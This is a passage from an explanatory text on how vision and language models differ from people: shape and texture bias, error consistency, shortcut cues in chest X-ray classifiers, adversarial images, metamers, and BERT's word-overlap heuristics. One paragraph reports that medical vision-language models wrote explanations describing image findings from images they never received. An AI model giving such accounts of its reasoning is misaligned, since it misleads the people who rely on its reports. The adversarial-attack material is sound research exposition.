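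Burgert and colleagues therefore avoided conflicting cues and removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into a 3-by-3 grid of tiles and shuffled them to destroy the overall layout, or into a 6-by-6 grid to destroy local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that spares strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the test, this time choosing from written names. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each observer kept.

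| Observer | Layout shuffled | Local shape shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from smoothing. Each shuffled tile is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture intact, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone should have lost little. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. They also find that a modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy that the same architecture kept under the fine shuffle. CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures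 with their captions, came closest to people in every column.

The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the distortions differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured them at nearly the same settings and found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates straight seams that ordinary photographs don't contain, and these may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Comparing people with ResNet-50 within a single column avoids the problem of unequal strength, since both saw the same pictures.

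### Winning a conflict and being needed

The results of the two experiments can both be right, because the cue-conflict experiment shows which cue determines the classification when cues disagree, while the cue-removal experiment shows how much recognition depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it.

A network can follow texture whenever texture and shape conflict, yet not need texture to recognise objects. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points for matching an image's texture, 2 points for matching its shape, and 1 point if it matches neither, then answers with the highest-scoring category. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2. The network chooses the texture category in every such conflict, so its shape bias is zero. If we remove the texture from an ordinary cat image, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other category gets 1, so the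 network still answers correctly.

A network can also have a high shape bias while rarely recognising shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a network that names the shape in 8% of conflict images and the texture in 2% with another that names them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, because the measure counts only answers that match the shape or the texture. But the first network's answer matches neither in 90% of images, so its high score doesn't show that it can recognise a shape once the texture has changed. Its score could even rise only because it became worse at recognising textures.

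Kim and colleagues also found that the score depends on the list of permitted answers. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second for an image, scoring that ignores "rabbit" because it is outside the experiment's categories gives the network credit for "cat". With the full list of answers, many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape 4% of the time on average and the texture 21%. With the short list, the averages were 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Those averages correspond to a shape bias of roughly 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one, for the same networks and images.

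The human figure of 95.9% probably overstates how strongly people favour shape over an equally clear texture, because people are unlikely to answer with a texture they can't identify. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. On Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures. This difficulty with textures doesn't explain the networks' answers. Unlike people, the networks named textures more often than shapes in the same images.

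As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 images called REFINED-BIAS. It contains ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each image shows one cue as cleanly as possible. They score each cue separately, by how high the network ranks the right category among all its possible answers, so a network can do well on both or badly on both. People's agreement rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

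Some researchers have since adopted the distinction between the cue a classifier favours when shape and texture conflict and the cues it needs to classify images. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, to bring a classifier's responses to the cue-conflict images close to people's. Citing Burgert and colleagues, it describes the result as a shift in preference towards shape rather than a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

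### Equalising the damage

The evidence on reliance shifted again in July 2026. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a distortion can reduce accuracy either because the network depends heavily on the cue or because the distortion destroyed more of the information that distinguishes categories. They developed the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) to compare distortions fairly.

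The calculation starts with fixed formulas that measure how much coarse and fine detail each region of a picture contains in each colour. No trained network is involved at this stage. A standard statistical method then finds the combinations of these measurements, at most 15, that best separate the 16 categories in undamaged pictures. With every picture expressed in those terms, the separability of the categories is

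J = S_B / S_W

where S_B measures how far the category averages lie from the overall average, and S_W measures how far individual pictures lie from the average of their own category. J is large when categories form tight, distant clusters. The index is the share of this separability that a distortion removes:

SDI = 1 − J_distorted / J_clean

For example, if a blur reduces J from 4 to 1, its SDI is 0.75.

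Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to remove texture. To disrupt shape, they bent pictures as if printed on a rubber sheet, which avoids the seams that shuffling creates. They tried many strengths of each and compared results at similar SDI values. All five ImageNet-trained convolutional networks tested, including ResNet-50, were less accurate on blurred pictures than on bent ones. By this measure, the networks depend more on texture than on shape.

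Jiang and colleagues also changed the distortions, so the matching alone may not explain this reversal. Before any matching, at a single representative strength, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blur than from bending. ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under bending. The choice of distortions may therefore explain much of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues.

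Blur also weakens edges as it removes texture. At that same strength, it reduced one measure of edge structure to 57% of its original value. Two distortions with the same SDI do equal damage only as measured by the fixed formulas. Jiang and colleagues say their conclusion depends on the distortions, networks, pictures and measurements they chose, though three other measures of separability showed broadly similar trends. They did not ask people to classify the distorted pictures, so their result compares texture with shape inside networks and does not show how networks differ from people.

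The two studies reach opposite conclusions, but their findings overlap. ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training loses a lot of accuracy when blur removes texture, and also when a fine shuffle breaks up local contours. Both changes destroy small-scale detail, and the dispute is partly about which kind of small-scale detail to call "texture".

### Failing on the same pictures

Shape bias is a single score computed over many images, so two observers can have the same score and still disagree about most individual images. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a finer test, error consistency, which measures whether two observers fail on the same images.

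Suppose two observers each classify 80% of pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Their expected agreement is therefore 0.68, even if they have nothing in common except their accuracy. Error consistency measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

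If the two are in fact right or wrong together on 74% of pictures, κ = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of responses, here about 19%, that one would have to copy from the other, while responding independently on the rest, to produce the same agreement.

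On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.068 with people, compared with 0.331 between people. The average between convolutional networks and people was also close to zero on line drawings. The networks agreed with each other more than people did, even when their architectures differed. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 0.711 with ResNet-50 and only 0.066 with people.

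A high κ, like any match in outputs, would not prove that two observers use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared method. A low κ is therefore evidence against a shared method, provided that people agree with one another on the same pictures and the network is about as accurate as they are. Accuracy matters because a network that classified every picture correctly would score exactly 0 with any person who made mistakes.

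The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even 400 pictures can give a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks. When they reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 networks with people, they still found that people agree more with each other than with networks. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

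### How close newer models come

Newer models have closed most of the gap with humans in shape bias but much less of the gap in error consistency. The figures below come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which uses a benchmark of 17 experiments with distorted or unusual images, including the cue-conflict set. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and Imagen is an image generator that other researchers had adapted to classify pictures.

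| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred pictures | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |

Models with a higher shape bias often do not have higher error consistency. ViT-22B has a much higher shape bias than OpenCLIP but a slightly lower error consistency. Imagen follows shape even more often than people do and is about as accurate as they are, but its error consistency with people is well below the error consistency between people.

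The result in the last row of the table required no retraining. Some researchers had suggested that Imagen resembled people because it had learned to generate images instead of only labelling them. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, its shape bias rose from 60% to 96% and its error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, the highest on the benchmark at that point apart from a filter they had fitted to the human data. They think blurring works because people in these experiments see each picture for only a fifth of a second, when the visual system passes on mostly coarse detail. The most effective blur closely matches measurements of human sensitivity at that viewing time.

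If this is right, part of the difference between people and networks came from the input they received rather than how they processed it. The result also shows that a network's shape bias is weak evidence of its mechanism. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, reached a shape bias of 80% when Wolff and colleagues blurred its pictures, which removed fine texture but left the network's weights unchanged. ResNet-50 had reached almost the same score, 81%, by learning new weights from stylised pictures.

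Training affects how closely a network resembles people even when its architecture stays fixed. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one network with different mixtures of two goals, naming the category of a picture and modelling which pictures are likely to occur. In all six comparisons with people, including shape bias and error consistency, a network trained on a mixture came closer to human results than networks trained on either goal alone.

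Vision-language models, which join an image network to a language model to answer questions about pictures, fall between the early convolutional networks and people in shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports shape biases from 53% to 74% when such models chose from a list of answers. Rewording the question could push the score as low as 49% or as high as 72%, so shape bias isn't a fixed property of a trained model. The models' errors largely matched those of their own image networks (error consistency of 0.51 to 0.79), which suggests that adding a language model leaves much of the error pattern unchanged.

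Newer vision-language models differ from people in other ways. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested seven other conflicts on recent open models. In one, the coarse detail of a picture shows one object and the fine detail another. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time, and the four models reported alongside them did so 42% to 60% of the time. When a written word was laid over a picture of something else, people named the pictured object 67.5% of the time and the same four models 57% to 93%. In three of the seven conflicts, all the models leaned the same way as people, for example by favouring an object in front over one behind it.

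*GestaltBench* (2026) tests the ability to combine local cues into a whole shape. On the same 60 items, GPT-5.5 scored 18%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and Qwen3.7-Plus 30%, while the two people who took that version scored 67%. That is a very small sample, but the average across all human participants was almost the same, at 66%. The gap varies greatly with the type of item. The best model scored 88% on one type, where people scored 71%, but only 18% on another, where people scored 89%.

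The original claim that convolutional networks recognise textures and people recognise shapes does not hold in general. ResNet-50 with basic ImageNet training does differ from people: it classifies by texture far more often when texture and shape conflict, loses far more accuracy when pictures lose their local structure, and makes different mistakes. But the size of the difference depends on the training, and whether texture or shape appears to matter more depends on which distortions the experimenters choose. Error consistency is the harder test for newer models, since even those that match people's shape bias still misclassify different pictures than people do.

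## Image features that predict the label and mean nothing to people

People can see texture, even if they rarely classify objects by it. Networks also use visual evidence that people would not think to use or cannot see. In medical imaging, such evidence has often stopped predicting the label when the images came from a new hospital. In ordinary photographs, researchers have found patterns that look like faint noise to people but let a network classify pictures it was not trained on.

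### Which hospital took the X-ray

The pneumonia detector mentioned earlier as an example of a shortcut comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new patients from those two systems and on patients from Indiana. The X-rays labeled "pneumonia" made up 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

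AUC is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two hospital systems it was trained on and 0.815 at Indiana.

Much of that 0.931 came from telling the two hospital systems apart. Within Mount Sinai alone the network scored 0.805, and within NIH alone 0.733. A rule that ranked X-rays only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the mixed test. It scored this high because about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from NIH. In about 73% of random pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both are from the same system, and the tie counts as half. This gives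 0.73 + 0.25/2, or roughly 0.86.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. To find its cues, they divided each image into 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region by itself pointed to NIH. The corners were especially informative, often because they contained the metal token that marks left or right. But covering the token would not have hidden the source, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. This may be because hospitals differ slightly in how they take, process and compress their images.

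To test whether the pneumonia detector used such cues, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the researchers varied only how those cases were split between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
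| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from was a stronger predictor of the disease, the network relied on it more, and the network's test score overstated its performance at other hospitals by a wider margin. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

The original detector had also learned something about lungs. It scored 0.815 at Indiana, which is no worse than its scores at Mount Sinai alone and NIH alone. It lost only the extra score there that it had gained by recognising hospitals.

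Early detectors for COVID-19 had a worse version of the same problem. Their developers often took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408, mostly cropped from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from NIH's collection of 112,120. The network did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays, where both groups came from one region, also did well on new X-rays from that region but badly on X-rays from other sources.

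DeGrave and colleagues located the cues in three steps. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, shoulders and image edges. Next, they trained an image generator to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive. It clouded the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also redrew the markers and borders. Finally, they edited the X-rays by hand. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by about a million and divided them for the positive one by about 280. At most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

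Testing at a new hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that, even at unfamiliar hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If men tested positive more often everywhere, a network could use sex to predict the label and keep its score without detecting the disease. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their detector's performance.

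More data does not necessarily help either, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes. How people assemble a collection seems to matter more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

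### Medical questions with the image removed

Newer systems take both images and text and answer in words, so they can be right without using the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six of them on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question included a short description of a patient and one or more images. The researchers then removed the images. The last column covers 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had agreed nobody could answer from the text alone.

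| Model | JAMA, with → without image | NEJM, with → without image | Image-dependent questions, with → without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% → 83% | 81% → 68% | 66% → 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% → 75% | 80% → 65% | 67% → 37% |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 69% | 67% → 37% | 46% → 3% |

GPT-5's accuracy on the JAMA questions barely fell when the images were removed. We can learn little about the model from this, because clinicians judged most of those questions answerable from the text, so a doctor might have done as well. We learn more from the questions that depend on the image. Guessing would score 20% on these, and GPT-5 and Gemini scored almost twice that without seeing the images. GPT-4o scored 3% because it usually declined to answer, as a careful doctor would.

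GPT-5's accuracy without the image came partly from the wrong options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with options from unrelated questions, that accuracy fell from 38% to 20%. The model had apparently relied on familiar combinations of questions and options, or remembered questions that were available online. GPT-5 did use the images when it had them, since the same replacement then raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. Unrelated options are easy to rule out by looking at the image.

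In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They see this as a sign that the models had memorised which pictures go with which answers. But if GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 17%. They also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

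The models' explanations were poor evidence of what information they had used. In a manual check, the researchers found correct answers with descriptions of findings in an image the model had never received. A reader would naturally have assumed that the model had based its answer on the image.

*MIRAGE* (2026) measures the same effect on benchmarks from various fields by dividing a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Lucky guesses raise this ratio, but guessing alone can't account for 70–80%. On a five-option test where a model scores 66% with images, random guessing would keep 30% of that accuracy.

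### How a tiny change flips a classification

The best-known kind of adversarial image is a photograph that someone has deliberately altered so slightly that people notice nothing, or only harmless-looking noise. A network may still classify an altered photograph of an elephant as a clock with high confidence.

The attacker computes the alteration much as a training program computes changes to a network's weights, but keeps the weights fixed and calculates how to change each pixel's value to raise the score for "clock". The attacker then changes every value slightly in that direction, recalculates and repeats, keeping each one within a small limit ε of its original value.

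The alteration can be tiny because it is spread over so many numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels square is made up of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a network's score for "clock" is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each number by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each adds 0.00004 to the score, and together they add 150,528 × 0.00004, or about 6. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.016. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes to the picture they behave enough like weighted sums for the attack to work. This is also why a network can classify a picture correctly despite random noise but misclassify it when an attacker adds a computed pattern of the same strength.

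Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations causing such errors often exploit patterns that predict the category. Many researchers had thought the errors were flaws unrelated to the objects in the pictures, caused by the huge number of possible images or by accidents in the training data.

They define the idea for two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any number that one can calculate from an image x, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

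average of y · f(x) > 0

so that it tends to be positive for one category and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose a feature f(x), multiplied by the label y (+1 or −1), averages 0.3 over ordinary pictures, but a change too small to see can shift f by 1. The feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can push the average down to −0.7, where the feature points to the wrong category. Ilyas and colleagues call this a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training selects features only for how well they predict the label, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over an invisible pattern that predicts equally well.

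### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by building a training set in which only patterns invisible to people could help a network learn to label real images correctly. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a network trained on it in the usual way.

1. They took a training picture, for example of a dog, and picked a target category at random, say "cat".
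2. They computed a faint alteration that made the trained network classify the picture as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although to a person it still shows a dog.
4. They repeated this for the whole training set, producing a collection that looks hopelessly mislabelled.
5. They trained a new network, from scratch, on this collection alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with their correct labels and no alterations.

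The new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary pictures correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and a network with normal training got 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the same procedure gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

No person could have learned to recognise cats from this collection. The pictures labelled "cat" showed dogs, ships and everything else equally often, so their visible content carried almost no information about the label. The new network must have learned from the only thing they had in common, the faint alteration towards "cat". Since what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs of cats, those photographs must already contain similar patterns.

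The alterations might also have added a little visible evidence for the new label, and Gabriel Goh found that such evidence could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment ruled this explanation out. The researchers chose the new labels by a fixed rule instead of at random, so that every dog, for instance, became a "cat". The visible content now predicted the new label perfectly, and a network that relied on it would call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero. The networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, which shows that they had learned the invisible patterns even though an easy, visible rule was available.

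Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial image works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that contain no predictive patterns, and networks trained on them learned nothing useful. The wider explanation is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

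If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a complete explanation of a network's decision will include patterns that mean nothing to people, and one that mentions only ears and tails will make sense but leave out part of what the network used.

The experiment doesn't show whether the invisible patterns would still predict the label under different conditions. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, and hospital markers would also predict the label in a test like that. The patterns could come from the cats themselves or from the way people collected and shrank the photographs.

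### Whether people respond to the same patterns

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) offers some evidence that the patterns belong to the objects. It points out that an adversarial image made for one network often fools others, including networks trained on different pictures, which led the researchers to wonder whether such images would also affect people.

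Comparisons of how easily people and networks are fooled are usually skewed, because an attacker can read a network's weights but not a brain's. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added a stage to ten networks that blurs the picture as the eye does, then computed alterations that fooled all ten at once. They showed the altered images to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random patterns. The alterations were fairly strong, at 32 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, though people with unlimited time still generally saw the original object.

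In one test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of images, they picked the category that the alteration favoured more often than chance. In another test, the right answer was available, and people made more mistakes when the researchers added the alteration to the picture than when they added the same alteration upside down. The upside-down version is equally strong, so the extra mistakes did not come merely from a noisier picture.

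In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used much weaker alterations. They showed people two versions of one picture, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. People tended to choose the picture the networks predicted. Even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, about 390 people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. The excess over 50% was small but statistically reliable, and stronger alterations had larger effects.

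A network that played no part in computing the alterations made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials, about 35 percentage points above chance, compared with 2 points for people. Some of this gap may come from people who weren't paying attention, but Veerabadran and colleagues attribute most of it to differences between human and machine vision. People seem to detect some of the same patterns but give them very little weight.

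Experiments with more obviously strange images have produced mixed results. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people could often guess which label a network had given to pictures that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that people made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and that their agreement with networks fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. This objection is weaker against Veerabadran and colleagues' test, in which people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on the question.

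### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

Adversarial images expose differences that matter to a network but not to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked instead for differences that are obvious to people but don't affect a network.

Each layer of a network can discard information. If a layer passes on only the sum of two pixels, the later layers receive the same input from 3 and 4 as from 7 and 0. Feather and colleagues used this to make images they call model metamers. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural picture, such as a photograph of a bird. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations at that layer. Every later layer works only from those activations, so the network gives the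 new image the same label.

If a network discarded only what people ignore, people would still recognise its metamers, which are images generated to produce the same activations in a chosen layer as an original photograph. Feather and colleagues tested this on ten image networks by asking people to sort metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, but those from the last layers mostly looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words showed the same pattern. Last-layer metamers were no more recognisable when image networks were trained without labels, or on stylised pictures to favour shape over texture.

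Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too, so the information a standard network discards is partly specific to that network. Adversarial alterations often carry over from one network to another, which is compatible with this finding because they show what a network responds to rather than what it ignores.

People might have their own metamers, which nobody could construct without access to the activity of a person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because some changes to a network's training or design made its metamers much easier for people to recognise. This suggests that a recognition system doesn't have to discard information in such an idiosyncratic way. Their search for metamers starts from random noise and may find some kinds more easily than others. That could distort comparisons between networks, but it can't explain why a network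 labels an image that looks like noise as a bird.

### What robust training changes

The main defence against adversarial images is adversarial training. For each training picture, the program first computes the small change that would hurt the network most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty on the altered picture. The quantity to make small becomes

(1/N) Σ max over δ of ℓ(f_w(x_i + δ), y_i)

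where δ is again a change within the permitted limit. A feature that an attacker can reverse with an invisible change now raises the penalty, so the network learns to rely on it less.

Adversarial training also makes networks somewhat more like people. In every comparison of image networks that Feather and colleagues made, it produced metamers that people recognised more often, while training with random noise of the same strength did not. But metamers from the last layers were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs.

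Robust networks are still far from reliable under attack. The usual test, AutoAttack, combines four methods of attack (*VanillaBench*, 2026). *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a range of networks built to resist attacks classified 70% to 79% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 39% to 54% when AutoAttack could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Their robustness also reduces their accuracy on ordinary photographs. The two networks that Veerabadran and colleagues compared, which had no such defence, reached about 86%.

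Greater robustness doesn't reliably bring a network closer to human vision. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a network resisted attacks and how easily people recognised its metamers. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with a fixed stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. The two resisted attacks equally well, but people recognised far more of the smoothing network's metamers.

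## Language tests passed for the wrong reasons

Collections of text, like collections of photographs, contain accidental patterns, and a language model can use them to pass a test of reading or reasoning. Two studies from 2019 found that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, did this. Much stronger models have since replaced BERT, but the studies are still useful because the researchers identified which pattern produced the right answers, then built a test in which it produced wrong ones.

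### Word overlap and the word "not"

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. After training on 392,702 such pairs from the MNLI collection, BERT was right on 84% of MNLI's test pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that BERT often just checked whether the words of the second sentence appeared in the first.

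"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A reader sees this by working out who paid whom, but a rule that only checks whether the first sentence contains every word of the second also gets the right answer. Swapping the two people in the first sentence gives "The actor was paid by the judge". It contains the same words, so the rule wrongly predicts the same implication, even though the judge has now paid the actor.

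MNLI had few training examples that would teach a network not to rely on the word rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which the rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it fails. About half of those 261 had a negation in the first sentence but not the second, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a network could handle these with a separate rule about negation.

They therefore built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first. The first sentence implies the second in half the pairs, so guessing would score 50%.

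| What the second sentence takes from the first | A pair where this misleads | BERT's accuracy when the implication holds | BERT's accuracy when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its words, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor / The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced / The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran / The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

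BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet BERT had done well in earlier tests of matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues think BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, but that it had not learned to use that information for inference from training on MNLI.

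People find HANS difficult too. Crowd workers scored 76%, even after the researchers had discarded everyone who failed simple control questions, and three linguists scored 97%. Some of the sentences resemble ones that psychologists use to trip readers up, such as "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", which leads some people to say that Jerry played the violin. But the crowd workers' mistakes apparently didn't come from following the word rule, because they did about equally well when the implication held (75%) and when it didn't (77%). BERT was nearly always right when the implication held and nearly always wrong when it didn't.

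BERT came even closer to people on a test of arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and the system must choose the one that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, report that BERT's best run scored 77%, compared with 80% for people without training in the task and 91% for people with it.

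The result surprised Niven and Kao because the items require world knowledge that nobody had supplied. Among the items BERT handled easily, they noticed that certain words were clues to the answer. In 64% of items, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and choosing that assumption was right 61% of the time. Other common words were weaker clues. Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, which left no argument to understand. Its best run still scored 71%.

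To remove the hints, they added a second version of each item with the claim reversed. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the assumption that all other search engines redirect to Google becomes the right one. Each assumption is now right in one version and wrong in the other, so any rule that looks only at the assumptions scores exactly 50%. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

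Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That fairly describes what it learned from this dataset, which had only 1,210 training items, but it is little evidence of what the same network could have learned from a larger and better balanced one.

### Exams written for people

Developers now often test language models on exams written for people, such as school and medical exams. It seems natural to interpret a high score as we would a student's. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what justifies that interpretation even for students, since an exam includes only a tiny fraction of the possible questions.

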